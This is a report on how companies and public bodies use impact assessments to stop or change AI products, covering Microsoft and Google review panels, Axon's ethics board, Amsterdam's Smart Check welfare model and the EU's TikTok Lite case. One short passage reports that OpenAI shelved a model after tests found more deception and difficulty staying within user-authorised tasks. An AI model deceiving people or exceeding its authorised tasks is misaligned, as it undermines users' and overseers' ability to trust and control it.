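Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes what happens to a reported case. A "Responsible AI Champ", an employee who promotes the rules within a division, gathers the facts and looks for guidance from similar cases. If there is no such guidance, the Champ takes the case to a panel of experts, which can recommend adding safeguards, narrowing the project or not pursuing it. Senior leaders decide novel, high-impact cases.

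That guide describes an older committee structure. According to the 2025 report, a specialist team within the Office of Responsible AI runs the reviews and issues requirements that often go beyond the Standard. A council led by Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, oversees the programme. It is less clear who can now stop a launch when a product team disputes the requirements.

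An HRIA may have helped create this system. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says the HRIA of AI that the company commissioned in 2018 helped establish its approach to governance. That assessment may therefore have affected products indirectly, through a procedure that staff later applied to each one. Microsoft's account is too general to show whether the assessment led to any particular refusal.

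### The documented decisions

Much of the public evidence comes from a Reuters investigation, republished by Claims Journal (2021), for which the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM gave interviews. The table also includes decisions that the companies announced themselves.

| Company | Product or request | Decision | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | General-purpose facial recognition | Not offered until Google had resolved open questions | Senior executives |
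| Google, 2020 | Credit scoring for a financial firm | Declined, along with all similar deals for the time being | Lemonaid |
| Google, 2020–21 | New tools for reading emotions | Held back | Executive council, then Iced Tea |
| Microsoft, by 2019 | Facial recognition for police on patrol | Declined | Panel on sensitive uses |
| Microsoft, 2021 | Software that copies a person's voice | Released with restrictions | Panel on sensitive uses, after consulting Smith |
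| Microsoft, 2022 | Emotion recognition in its face service | Withdrawn, with an exception for accessibility | Not stated |
| IBM, 2020 | Facial recognition to spot fevers and masks | Declined | AI ethics board |

Google announced its 2018 decision on facial recognition in a blog post by Kent Walker, a senior executive. Biometric Update's *Google Cloud pauses facial recognition offering to work out responsible use challenges* quotes Walker as saying the company would not sell such a service "before working through important technology and policy questions". Google therefore postponed the product without ruling it out. The American Civil Liberties Union called this a strong first step and promised to keep up the pressure. Amazon was already selling facial recognition, so Google was giving up business that a competitor was willing to take.

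### The credit-scoring refusal

The credit-scoring case is the most detailed. In September 2020 a financial firm asked Google Cloud to help it use AI to decide whom to lend to. Google thought the market for such work could be worth billions of dollars a year. In October the Lemonaid committee, made up of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, voted unanimously against the project.

They objected that the software would have to learn from past lending. If a bank had long turned down applicants from one neighbourhood, a model trained on its decisions could learn to treat an address there as a sign of risk, even without data on the applicants' race. Lemonaid concluded that the system could repeat discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups.

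Lemonaid had rejected three similar requests in the previous year, including one from a credit card company. This time it told the division to turn down every deal involving creditworthiness until Google could resolve the problem. Tracy Pizzo Frey, a committee member, and her counterpart in sales had both wanted a general ruling. With a clear rule, a sales team spends less time pursuing deals that a committee would later reject.

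This refusal is better evidence that Google would turn down money than the celebrity tool is. But about six months later, the same division won the Nimbus contract. The outcomes may have differed partly because the financial firm needed Google to build something for it, so Google could prevent the harm by declining the work. Nimbus gave a government access to a large set of existing tools, and the main risk was how its agencies would use them.

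The credit policy was also meant to be temporary. Lemonaid told the sales team that Google Cloud hoped to develop credit products once research on bias had advanced far enough. The account dates from 2021, so it doesn't show whether Google has since lifted the restriction.

### Emotion recognition at Google and Microsoft

In 2020 Google's executive council held back new services for reading emotions, partly because people in different cultures associate different expressions with the same feeling. Iced Tea, an internal review committee, then blocked 13 emotions that the cloud division had planned to add to an image tool, including embarrassment and contentment. But the tool had been sorting faces into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise since 2015, and those four labels were still under review in September 2021.

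Lemonaid also turned away a customer that wanted to use breathing and tone of voice to measure how stressed callers to its support line were. Moore told Kahn that the risk of racial or ethnic bias was too high.

On 21 June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Azure Face service would stop inferring emotions and attributes such as age and gender. It closed these features to new customers that day and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. The company cited privacy, the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are, and the difficulty of linking expressions to feelings across different groups of people.

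Microsoft said it was bringing the service into line with its new Responsible AI Standard, which requires a system to be a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve. This documents a link between an internal rule and a withdrawal, although outside experts had made some of the same criticisms. Because the rule concerns whether a product works, it can lead to a refusal without proof of a human rights violation. For example, an employer that rejects applicants because software has misread their faces may discriminate against them, but reviewers only need to show that the software cannot read faces reliably.

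The withdrawal was limited, because Microsoft kept the technology for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, an app for people with disabilities. *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that Microsoft had promised to end only open-ended access through Azure Face. For all other systems that infer emotions, the company promised only careful analysis.

On the same day, Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply for access to facial recognition and state what they wanted it for. It had first tried such controls on Custom Neural Voice, its software for copying voices, as a result of an internal review. The panel on sensitive uses had debated that product for more than two years, because it could give a voice back to people who had lost theirs but could also produce political deepfakes. Microsoft then released it to approved customers, with a check that the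 speaker had consented.

### Facial recognition for police patrols

Microsoft's reasons for refusing a California police agency were the most directly about human rights. In April 2019 Microsoft's Brad Smith said at Stanford University that the agency had wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over. According to the Reuters report in Claims Journal (2019), Microsoft concluded that officers would wrongly hold women and minorities more often, because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men. Smith said the company had also declined to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House rated "not free", because doing so would have suppressed freedom of assembly.

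Microsoft's training guide describes what appears to be the same police case. A law enforcement agency proposed using facial recognition for traffic stops, for checking people into prison and for confirming prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The panel considered each use separately. It refused to support its use in traffic stops, but allowed a trial inside the prison if staff received training, people kept control of the system and the agency consulted Microsoft again before expanding it.

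The guide says the customer "decided not to pursue" the use in traffic stops after Microsoft explained its concerns, which sounds milder than the refusal Smith described. The result was the same, because the panel had already decided that Microsoft would not support that use.

Microsoft later wrote a similar restriction into the terms of its Azure OpenAI service. HotHardware's *Microsoft Roadblocks Police Use Of Its AI Tool For Facial Recognition* quotes a clause that bans police anywhere in the world from using the service for real-time facial recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras in uncontrolled settings. The wording closely matches the situation the panel rejected, though Microsoft may have had other reasons for the clause. The clause also applies to customers whose requests no panel will review.

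### How many products do the reviews stop?

Microsoft reports that its staff have submitted more than 1,900 sensitive uses for review since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. In the same twelve months, the company carried out nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features, compared with more than 1,300 in 2024.

Of the latest sensitive uses in the 2026 report, more than 30% involved AI agents or similar autonomous tools, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. The breakdown does not include how many Microsoft refused, delayed or changed. The published figures are compatible with five refusals in 1,900 cases or with 500, which would suggest very different processes.

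Microsoft's case studies are mostly about safeguards. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for a user, went through a sensitive use review because it acts with some independence. Microsoft made it ask for approval before sending or changing anything the user had not already authorised, and made it refuse requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance. The company released the agent to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June. The product team might have made some of these design changes without the review.

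Refusals are also hard to verify because companies choose which ones to talk about. Microsoft would not name the customers Smith had mentioned, so nobody could ask the police agency for its account or find out whether it bought the technology elsewhere. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* again uses the California case as the example of a declined project, four years after Smith first described it. A company that refused many deals would presumably have newer examples, unless confidentiality prevented it from using them.

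Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that he would welcome transparent and independent company committees but did not think they were realistic, and preferred external oversight. The reviewers who can refuse a product work for the company that would sell it, and its executives can change the rules the reviewers apply, as Google did when it removed the prohibitions from its AI Principles in 2025.

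### Axon's outside ethics board

In 2018 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an ethics board of outsiders, including academics, civil liberties advocates and people with police experience. The board could advise Axon but could not block a product.

In its first report, in June 2019, Axon's ethics board advised against putting face matching on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough and performed unequally across races and other groups. Axon accepted the advice and said it would not sell such a product for the time being. The advice, the reasons and the company's answer were all public, so this is one of the best-documented cases of an outside review restricting a product.

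The board had less influence over drones. In spring 2022 it voted eight to four against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, that May, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, publicly proposed putting such drones in schools, which went far beyond the trial the board had rejected. Within days, nine members resigned and Axon paused the project.

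Axon announced the drones despite the board's vote. It paused the project only after public criticism and a revolt by most of the board, so the pause is weak evidence that the board's original advice influenced the company. Unlike employees on an internal committee, the board members could resign and explain why without losing their livelihoods.

The restriction on face matching did not last either. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, had begun testing Axon body cameras that could recognise about 7,000 people on a watch list. Axon described the test as research rather than a product launch. The company had never promised a permanent ban, but by then it had kept face matching off its cameras for about six years.

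### Meta's automated reviews

Employees can refuse a product only if they see it before launch. In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had examined most new features for problems such as privacy violations, harm to children and the spread of false or violent content. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements the team had to meet before launch.

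Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts could be true if Meta regarded many decisions in those areas as routine. Much would then depend on how the software classified features as routine.

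Meta went ahead with the change. In October 2025 it cut jobs in the group responsible for risk reviews and told staff that automated checks had reduced the need for manual ones.

Automated review can be sensible when a company releases thousands of minor changes, and it may apply a settled rule more consistently than a tired reviewer would. Microsoft also uses software to assign the relevant requirements to a generative AI product after employees answer a few factual questions about it, with additional quality checks. Automation is less suited to the cases in which companies have refused products. A questionnaire written before anyone had thought of the problem might have covered whether the factory safety detector stored workers' faces, but not whether a manager could use it against a union. Moore told Kahn that it made him "really angry" to hear people claim that an automatic system could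 check for such problems.

### OpenAI's shelved model

An internal review can stop a launch when a product must pass it to be released, as a recent decision at OpenAI shows. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

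This safety review did not assess human rights, but OpenAI had set a standard before it knew the result and enforced that standard against a major product shortly before release.

Microsoft makes a comparable commitment in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce under its framework for the most capable models, which covers help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy. For sensitive uses, including those that threaten human rights, the report promises notification and "additional governance steps" but makes no equivalent commitment to pause.

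Some human rights harms would be hard to turn into a pass mark, since no test can measure how many people would stay away from a protest because of a camera. Others would be easier. A company could refuse to release face-matching software until its false match rate was below a fixed limit for women and men of every major ethnic group, and it could publish that limit before testing.

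## Dutch public bodies, fifteen pilot assessments and Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model

In 2023 Amsterdam tried out a welfare model on real applicants, measured how fair and accurate it was, and abandoned it after seeing the results. The city had also assessed the model using the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a discussion tool that the Dutch government encourages public bodies to use, but that assessment had not prevented the trial. Other organisations tested the FRAIA in fifteen pilots in 2023. Participants found the discussions useful, but the published findings do not identify any algorithm that an organisation changed or stopped as a result.

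### The FRAIA's four parts

Utrecht University developed the FRAIA in 2020 and 2021 for the Dutch interior ministry. Public bodies can use it when they plan to build or buy an algorithm, or to evaluate one they already have. Each assessment examines a single algorithm, and the form has four parts:

1. Why the organisation wants the algorithm, including its aims, the legal basis and who is responsible.
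2. What the algorithm consists of, meaning the data that goes in and the way the software processes it.
3. How staff will use the output and supervise the system.
4. Which fundamental rights the algorithm affects, how seriously, and whether its benefits justify the interference.

A municipality might want software to predict which rented homes are overcrowded, so that inspectors know where to visit. Its staff would first set out the harm overcrowding does and the law that allows inspections. They would then examine whether old inspection records are reliable enough to learn from, and whether an inspector could ignore a prediction. In the last part, they would weigh the visits against tenants' right to privacy at home and consider whether acting on complaints would work just as well.

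A mixed group of lawyers, technical staff, privacy officers and managers answers the questions together, with a facilitator who has no stake in the project. *FRAIA* (Muis, 2024), a presentation by one of the tool's authors, lists three intended results: an informed decision, a record of how the organisation reached it, and greater awareness of the ethical issues. Only the first can change a deployment, because an organisation could achieve the other two and still run the same algorithm.

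### Five hours of discussion

To spread use of the tool, the ministry commissioned Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde, a government pool of technology specialists, to guide volunteers through it. Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) describe the results in *FRAIA in action*. Fourteen organisations took part, The Hague twice. Half were municipalities, and the others included the tax authority, the Education Inspectorate and the Royal Marechaussee, a military police force. The algorithms came from areas such as social services, public order, transport and ecology. One participant, the Open State Foundation, had not quite finished when the report came out.

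The standard format for each pilot was about five hours of discussion, usually spread over two or three days, with groups of three to twenty people. Rijks ICT Gilde told participants in advance that they would not complete a full, in-depth FRAIA or receive a final ruling on their algorithm. Its facilitators sometimes wanted to discuss a subject, such as data quality, in more depth, but often had time to cover it only in the abstract.

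Five hours is enough to notice that an algorithm might treat some groups worse than others, but someone has to run it and count the errors to find out whether it does. Utrecht's researchers saw the sessions as a starting point and considered this testing the organisation's own job.

The pilots covered algorithms at several stages of development, but almost all were already built or in use. An assessment at that point can still lead an organisation to restrict or withdraw a system. But the participants often had to discuss questions that the developers had answered weeks or months earlier, when a different answer would have been easier to adopt. Straatman and her co-authors say the FRAIA can guide the design of a new project, or contribute to a go/no-go decision on one near completion.

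### Unsettled purposes

Participants reacted positively. Those who had doubted the value of the sessions were pleasantly surprised, and many learned for the first time how colleagues in other roles had made decisions about the algorithm. Participants also complained that the process was slow, that some questions were unclear and that much of it repeated the DPIA.

The more serious problem was that some organisations had not thought about why they were doing the assessment. Straatman and colleagues list questions the organisations should have settled beforehand, including who would receive the completed form, whether it would inform a go/no-go decision, and who would make that decision. Without answers, a group could agree that an algorithm was disproportionate but have no one to report that conclusion to.

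Some organisations also treated the FRAIA as a condition they had to meet before using an algorithm. The report warns that this could turn it into a "checkbox", with staff writing whatever answers would get the project through. It states that the FRAIA "does not test; it facilitates". If a group concludes that an algorithm is unnecessary or affects rights disproportionately, the organisation has reason to revise or stop it, but a favourable conclusion does not mean the organisation should go ahead.

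That distinction is sensible but hard to maintain. A project manager with a deadline will probably read a completed form with no objections as permission. The FRAIA also has no pass mark, and participants often could not tell when they had answered a question adequately. A determined team could therefore finish the form without resolving the problem it had found.

Few of the people who took part in the pilots were likely to be affected by the algorithms. The full list of their roles includes "citizen" once, among dozens of officials, lawyers, analysts and outside developers. Some organisations asked what a citizens' panel would add.

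### No count of changed algorithms

Straatman and colleagues do not report how many algorithms the organisations altered, delayed or dropped. The closest they come is reporting that some discussions raised ethical problems serious enough for the team to review the case with the people responsible. One participant also said the FRAIA had revealed things the organisation needed to act on. They do not say what either group then did.

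The design of the study explains much of this. The ministry wanted to promote the tool and collect feedback on it, so the evaluation questionnaire concentrated on the sessions. It included a question about what participants would do with the results, but some answered immediately after the last meeting, before they could have done anything. Utrecht did not normally have access to the completed forms, and the researchers made the feedback anonymous. Participants also complained that the form had no action list, which would have given a later researcher something to check.

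Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst returned to the fifteen pilots in *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (Journal of Responsible Technology, 2025). In the abstract, they recommend ways to run such assessments and call for an informal community of users, but they do not mention any changed or cancelled algorithm either.

The record therefore does not show whether several organisations fixed serious faults or all of them carried on as planned. Even a count of cancellations would have needed careful interpretation, because the participants had volunteered. They already had some interest in the subject, and the researchers acknowledge that this made a very risky or controversial algorithm less likely to appear. A low count might have reflected harmless algorithms, and even a high one would have been weak evidence about organisations that never wanted an assessment.

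The ministry first invited only municipalities, but widened the invitation because too few applied. Some organisations lacked staff, while others had no suitable algorithm or little internal support for reviewing one. The bodies that most needed an assessment may have been among those that did not take part.

### A signature in Rotterdam

In *FRAIA in Action* (2024), an interview published by the Government of the Netherlands, Julia Straatman said that the FRAIA often remained a one-off exercise. She gave Rotterdam as a good example of how to make it routine. The city first does a short scan of every algorithm it has or plans to develop, to determine which ones need a FRAIA. A named person must then sign off on the results and is accountable for them.

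The signature addresses the problem of unsettled purposes, because the group knows who will receive its findings. That person does not have to refuse anything, however. The signature's value would be clearer if Rotterdam published cases in which someone had declined to sign.

The Dutch cabinet has said public bodies must do a human rights assessment for all new high-risk AI and algorithms. In February 2026 the government released a simpler version of the FRAIA and a separate guidance document, according to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026). The new version follows Article 27 of the EU AI Act more closely, but the government still describes it as an aid to discussion and decisions, not a simple checklist.

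### Amsterdam's welfare model

Much more is known about how assessments and tests affected Smart Check, the welfare model that Amsterdam began designing in 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is an account by journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, who obtained several versions of the model and its results and interviewed the people who built it and those who opposed it.

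When someone applied for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looked for irregularities and could pass the application to investigators, who could request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Payment could be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted software to take over the first screening so that it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

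Dutch officials had reason to be careful with algorithms. The national government had used one to draw up risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns how each input raises or lowers a score and adds the effects together. Staff can see how much each input contributed to an applicant's result, which is difficult with many other machine-learning methods. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including a person's assets, previous benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, along with postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56 for further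 investigation.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two problems with this data. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of one group, the model could reproduce that bias. Staff had also judged more than half of the training cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. A model trained on so many suspicious cases may flag too many people when applied to ordinary ones.

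A high score led to a review by staff rather than an automatic refusal. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official description of the system, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigation. If so, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision. Amsterdam also trained staff not to trust the model too readily.

### The recipients' council

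In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), which uses the model's Dutch name, credits the council with valuable input on the model's design and use. But Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, told the journalists that "everyone was against it."

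In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to particular inputs, including year of birth, which it considered discriminatory to use as a sign of fraud.

The developers then removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, and used fewer inputs than they had originally considered. This was a design change on the scale of outcomes, and Openresearch.amsterdam links it directly to the council's advice. The city accepted the criticism it could address within the project, but went ahead despite the council's objection to the project itself.

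Three other reviewers approved: the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. Amsterdam also completed a DPIA, a FRAIA and a separate AI impact assessment. According to the Algorithm Register, these showed how far the city could reduce the risks and which would remain, but the entry links only to the DPIA. So its readers cannot see what the FRAIA participants thought of the model or whether they recommended any change.

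### The first bias test

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Human experts re-examined the applications it flagged to see which flags were right. The exercise had no consequences for the applicants.

The city had to define fairness before it could judge whether the model was fair. The table gives four possible measures, with the figures Lighthouse Reports published for the original model.

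| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged applicants, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags, out of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |

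The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of the measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The figures imply that reviewers had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data to be worth investigating, against 47% of the Dutch. When these rates differ, making a model equal on one measure usually makes it unequal on another.

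Suppose a model wrongly flags 150 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, and correctly flags 350 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 210 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants. The false positive share is 15% in both groups, but 30% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants are wrong, compared with 42% of those on Dutch applicants.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share as its measure because its officials reasoned that an investigation without cause was the main harm and that each group should bear an equal share of it. This was a decision about values, and the recipients' council might well have preferred a measure that reduced the total number of investigations.

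In the first results on the city's chosen measure, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, the city might have assumed that dropping the model would remove the discrimination.

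### Reweighting the data

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts when the model is trained. Among applicants who had merited investigation, non-Western cases now counted for less and Western cases for more. Among those who had not, non-Western cases counted for more and Western cases for less. The model did not use nationality as an input, but reweighting reduced what it could learn from other characteristics that correlated with nationality.

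The retrained model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In internal tests, it appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

The correction had covered only nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that they did relatively worse after the reweighting. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned officials that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that the city would struggle to detect this. He thought no technical adjustment could make it right to use such a model on welfare applicants.

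### The live pilot

The city council had not voted on the project and learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it. Accounts differ on the exact dates, but Amsterdam was using the model on incoming applications by June and had finished by September. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

Amsterdam had set two main tests for the pilot. The model had to treat groups fairly, and it had to identify the applications that needed investigation better than caseworkers did. According to the journalists, it failed both:

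| | Before the pilot, after reweighting | During the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally likely to be wrongly flagged | Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged |
| Gender | Not corrected; the original model had been harder on men | Women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged |
| Accuracy | Apparently 20% better than caseworkers | About the same as caseworkers |
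| Number of investigations | Expected to fall | Rose |

Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold, 0.56, too low. Because so many of the training cases had merited investigation, the model flagged too many ordinary applicants at that score. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but nobody has convincingly explained why the bias reversed. Because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, the city could also no longer compare bias in the two methods on the same applications.

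Openresearch.amsterdam, by contrast, reports that the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the performance results is more persuasive because Lighthouse published its method and the underlying figures. But the city ran Lighthouse's tests on its own confidential data and could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, so the numbers can still be disputed.

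The two accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 wrong flags, and the difference of 18 people could be due to chance. The gap is worrying in a system that must not discriminate, but it may not prove that the model was biased.

### Why the city stopped

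In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." According to Openresearch.amsterdam, he stopped it because the city could not be certain that the model would meet its requirement not to discriminate. De Koning gave the journalists a similar explanation. He and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. In April 2024 the council agreed to end the project.

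The pilot's measured results were probably the main reason Amsterdam abandoned the model. The alderman made his decision about three months after the pilot, and his reason concerned one of the two things the pilot was meant to establish. The city's earlier documents had been optimistic. Its register entry said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and selected applications better than staff did. The entry, last edited in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes those claims and omits the pilot's results.

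The pilot was also temporary, and the city had said it would determine afterwards whether the new method was better for residents. Continuing therefore required a new decision, and the team had to argue for more time with disappointing figures that an alderman would have to defend in public. If Smart Check had gone straight into permanent use, an official who wanted to end it would have had to argue for switching it off.

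Amsterdam also required assurance that the model did not discriminate, so an inconclusive bias test was enough to end the project. By contrast, Microsoft's first review of its work for Israel's Ministry of Defense allowed the services to continue because it found "no evidence" of harm.

Other influences contributed. De Zwart formally advised the city to give up the algorithm in early November 2023, weeks before the announcement. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify that risk. The second argument was much stronger after the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions growing political pressure, and Groot Wassink later told councillors that other parties would rightly have criticised him if a pilot had shown enormous bias. The childcare scandal had made such criticism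 especially damaging.

The FRAIA may have helped indirectly, perhaps by leading officials to make non-discrimination a condition. No public document shows this, and the city had used the bias test to decide the model's future since 2022. Amsterdam completed the FRAIA and still put the model into live use. De Zwart told the journalists that the city had followed every recommendation for responsible AI, including a human rights assessment, yet had continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea."

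### The objections that came first

The recipients' council had asked the city to stop about 20 months before it did. The council was right that discrimination was a serious risk, although the groups affected changed. The first tests had shown bias against men and migrants, but the pilot model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Van der Vliet said the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed the pilot.

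If the city had followed the council's advice in March 2022, it would have saved part of the roughly €500,000 it estimates it spent, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It would also have spared some applicants an unnecessary investigation. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved the project, citing how strongly people felt about the benefits system. That may be true, but the council had also made specific arguments about proportionality and privacy. Testing for bias could not resolve these, because even a perfectly fair model would have processed every applicant's data to find a small number of fraudulent ones.

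Amsterdam had no obligation to follow the advice. Soon afterwards, it dissolved the council by repealing the ordinance that had established it, on a proposal dated December 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Nothing connects this to Smart Check, but the council would not be there to advise on a later welfare project.

Using a pilot to find out whether a system works can harm people, because it exposes them to the errors it is meant to measure. Amsterdam could have run the retrained model on new applications without letting anyone act on its scores, then compared them with caseworkers' decisions. This would have caused no additional investigations. It would not have shown how staff behaved when they saw a flag, so a short live pilot might still have been necessary, but perhaps only for a model that had passed the first test.

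### Back to the caseworkers

The city fully withdrew Smart Check. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

The applicants went back to a caseworker process that the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, thought the decision left this problem unaddressed, since many of de Zwart's criticisms applied to caseworkers too. The caseworkers flagged fewer people than the model did, so fewer were exposed to a mistaken investigation. But the city had tried to correct the bias in the software and made no comparable attempt with its staff. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

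## Assessment duties already in force for EU platforms and US federal agencies

Amsterdam chose to test Smart Check and set its own conditions for keeping it, but rules already in force require large online platforms in the EU and most US federal agencies to assess certain risks. (The EU AI Act's requirement for a fundamental rights impact assessment has not yet taken effect.) The European Commission used the EU rules to make TikTok withdraw a feature in 2024, even though TikTok had cleared the launch in its own analysis. Under the US rules, an agency that does not complete the required assessments in time must stop using the system. Agencies have delayed, relabelled and retired many systems, but the published figures do not show that any was stopped because of an impact assessment.

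### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of the population (European Board for Digital Services, *Report on systemic risks and mitigations*, 2026). These include TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram.

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from how their service works or how people use it. These risks include harm to fundamental rights such as dignity, privacy, data protection, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection. As in an HRIA, the company weighs how severe and how likely each harm is. The duty extends to "related systems, including algorithmic systems", so it can cover a recommendation algorithm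 or a built-in chatbot.

A company must repeat the assessment at least once a year. It must also do one before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks, and promptly send the results to the Commission and a national regulator. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and can order it to suspend a feature during an investigation.

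The duty to assess before launch is weakened by letting the company make the first judgement about whether a feature is critical. Suppose a video platform adds a tool that animates photographs of real people. If its staff decide that the effect on systemic risks will be minor, they can launch the tool without sending anyone a report, and the Commission may first hear of it from the news. The Commission can dispute the staff's judgement, but by then people are already using the tool.

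### TikTok Lite's reward programme

The first case that the Commission closed under the DSA depended on this judgement, though it concerned a platform feature rather than chiefly an AI product. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain. Its reward programme gave users points for watching videos, liking them, following creators, inviting friends and logging in every day. They could exchange these points for gift cards or for virtual coins to send to creators. The Commission feared that the programme would encourage addictive use, particularly among children.

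The Commission asked TikTok for its risk assessment, but the company did not supply the required information even after the deadlines were extended, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the TikTok Lite Rewards programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. In July the company offered to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal. Both promises became legally binding on 5 August, 105 days after the case began, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024).

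In that announcement, the Commission said it was concerned that TikTok had launched the programme "without a prior diligent assessment". The word "diligent" matters because TikTok had done some analysis. The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2024), the Polish text of its official summary, records TikTok's argument that it owed no special assessment before launch because a preliminary analysis had found that the programme should not have a critical impact. The analysis was dated 31 March 2024 and TikTok called it a "Critical Impact Risk Assessment", according to a passage of the decision quoted in Mateescu's (2025) public request for the document, *Document related to the COMMISSION DECISION of 5.8.2024 Tik Tok*.

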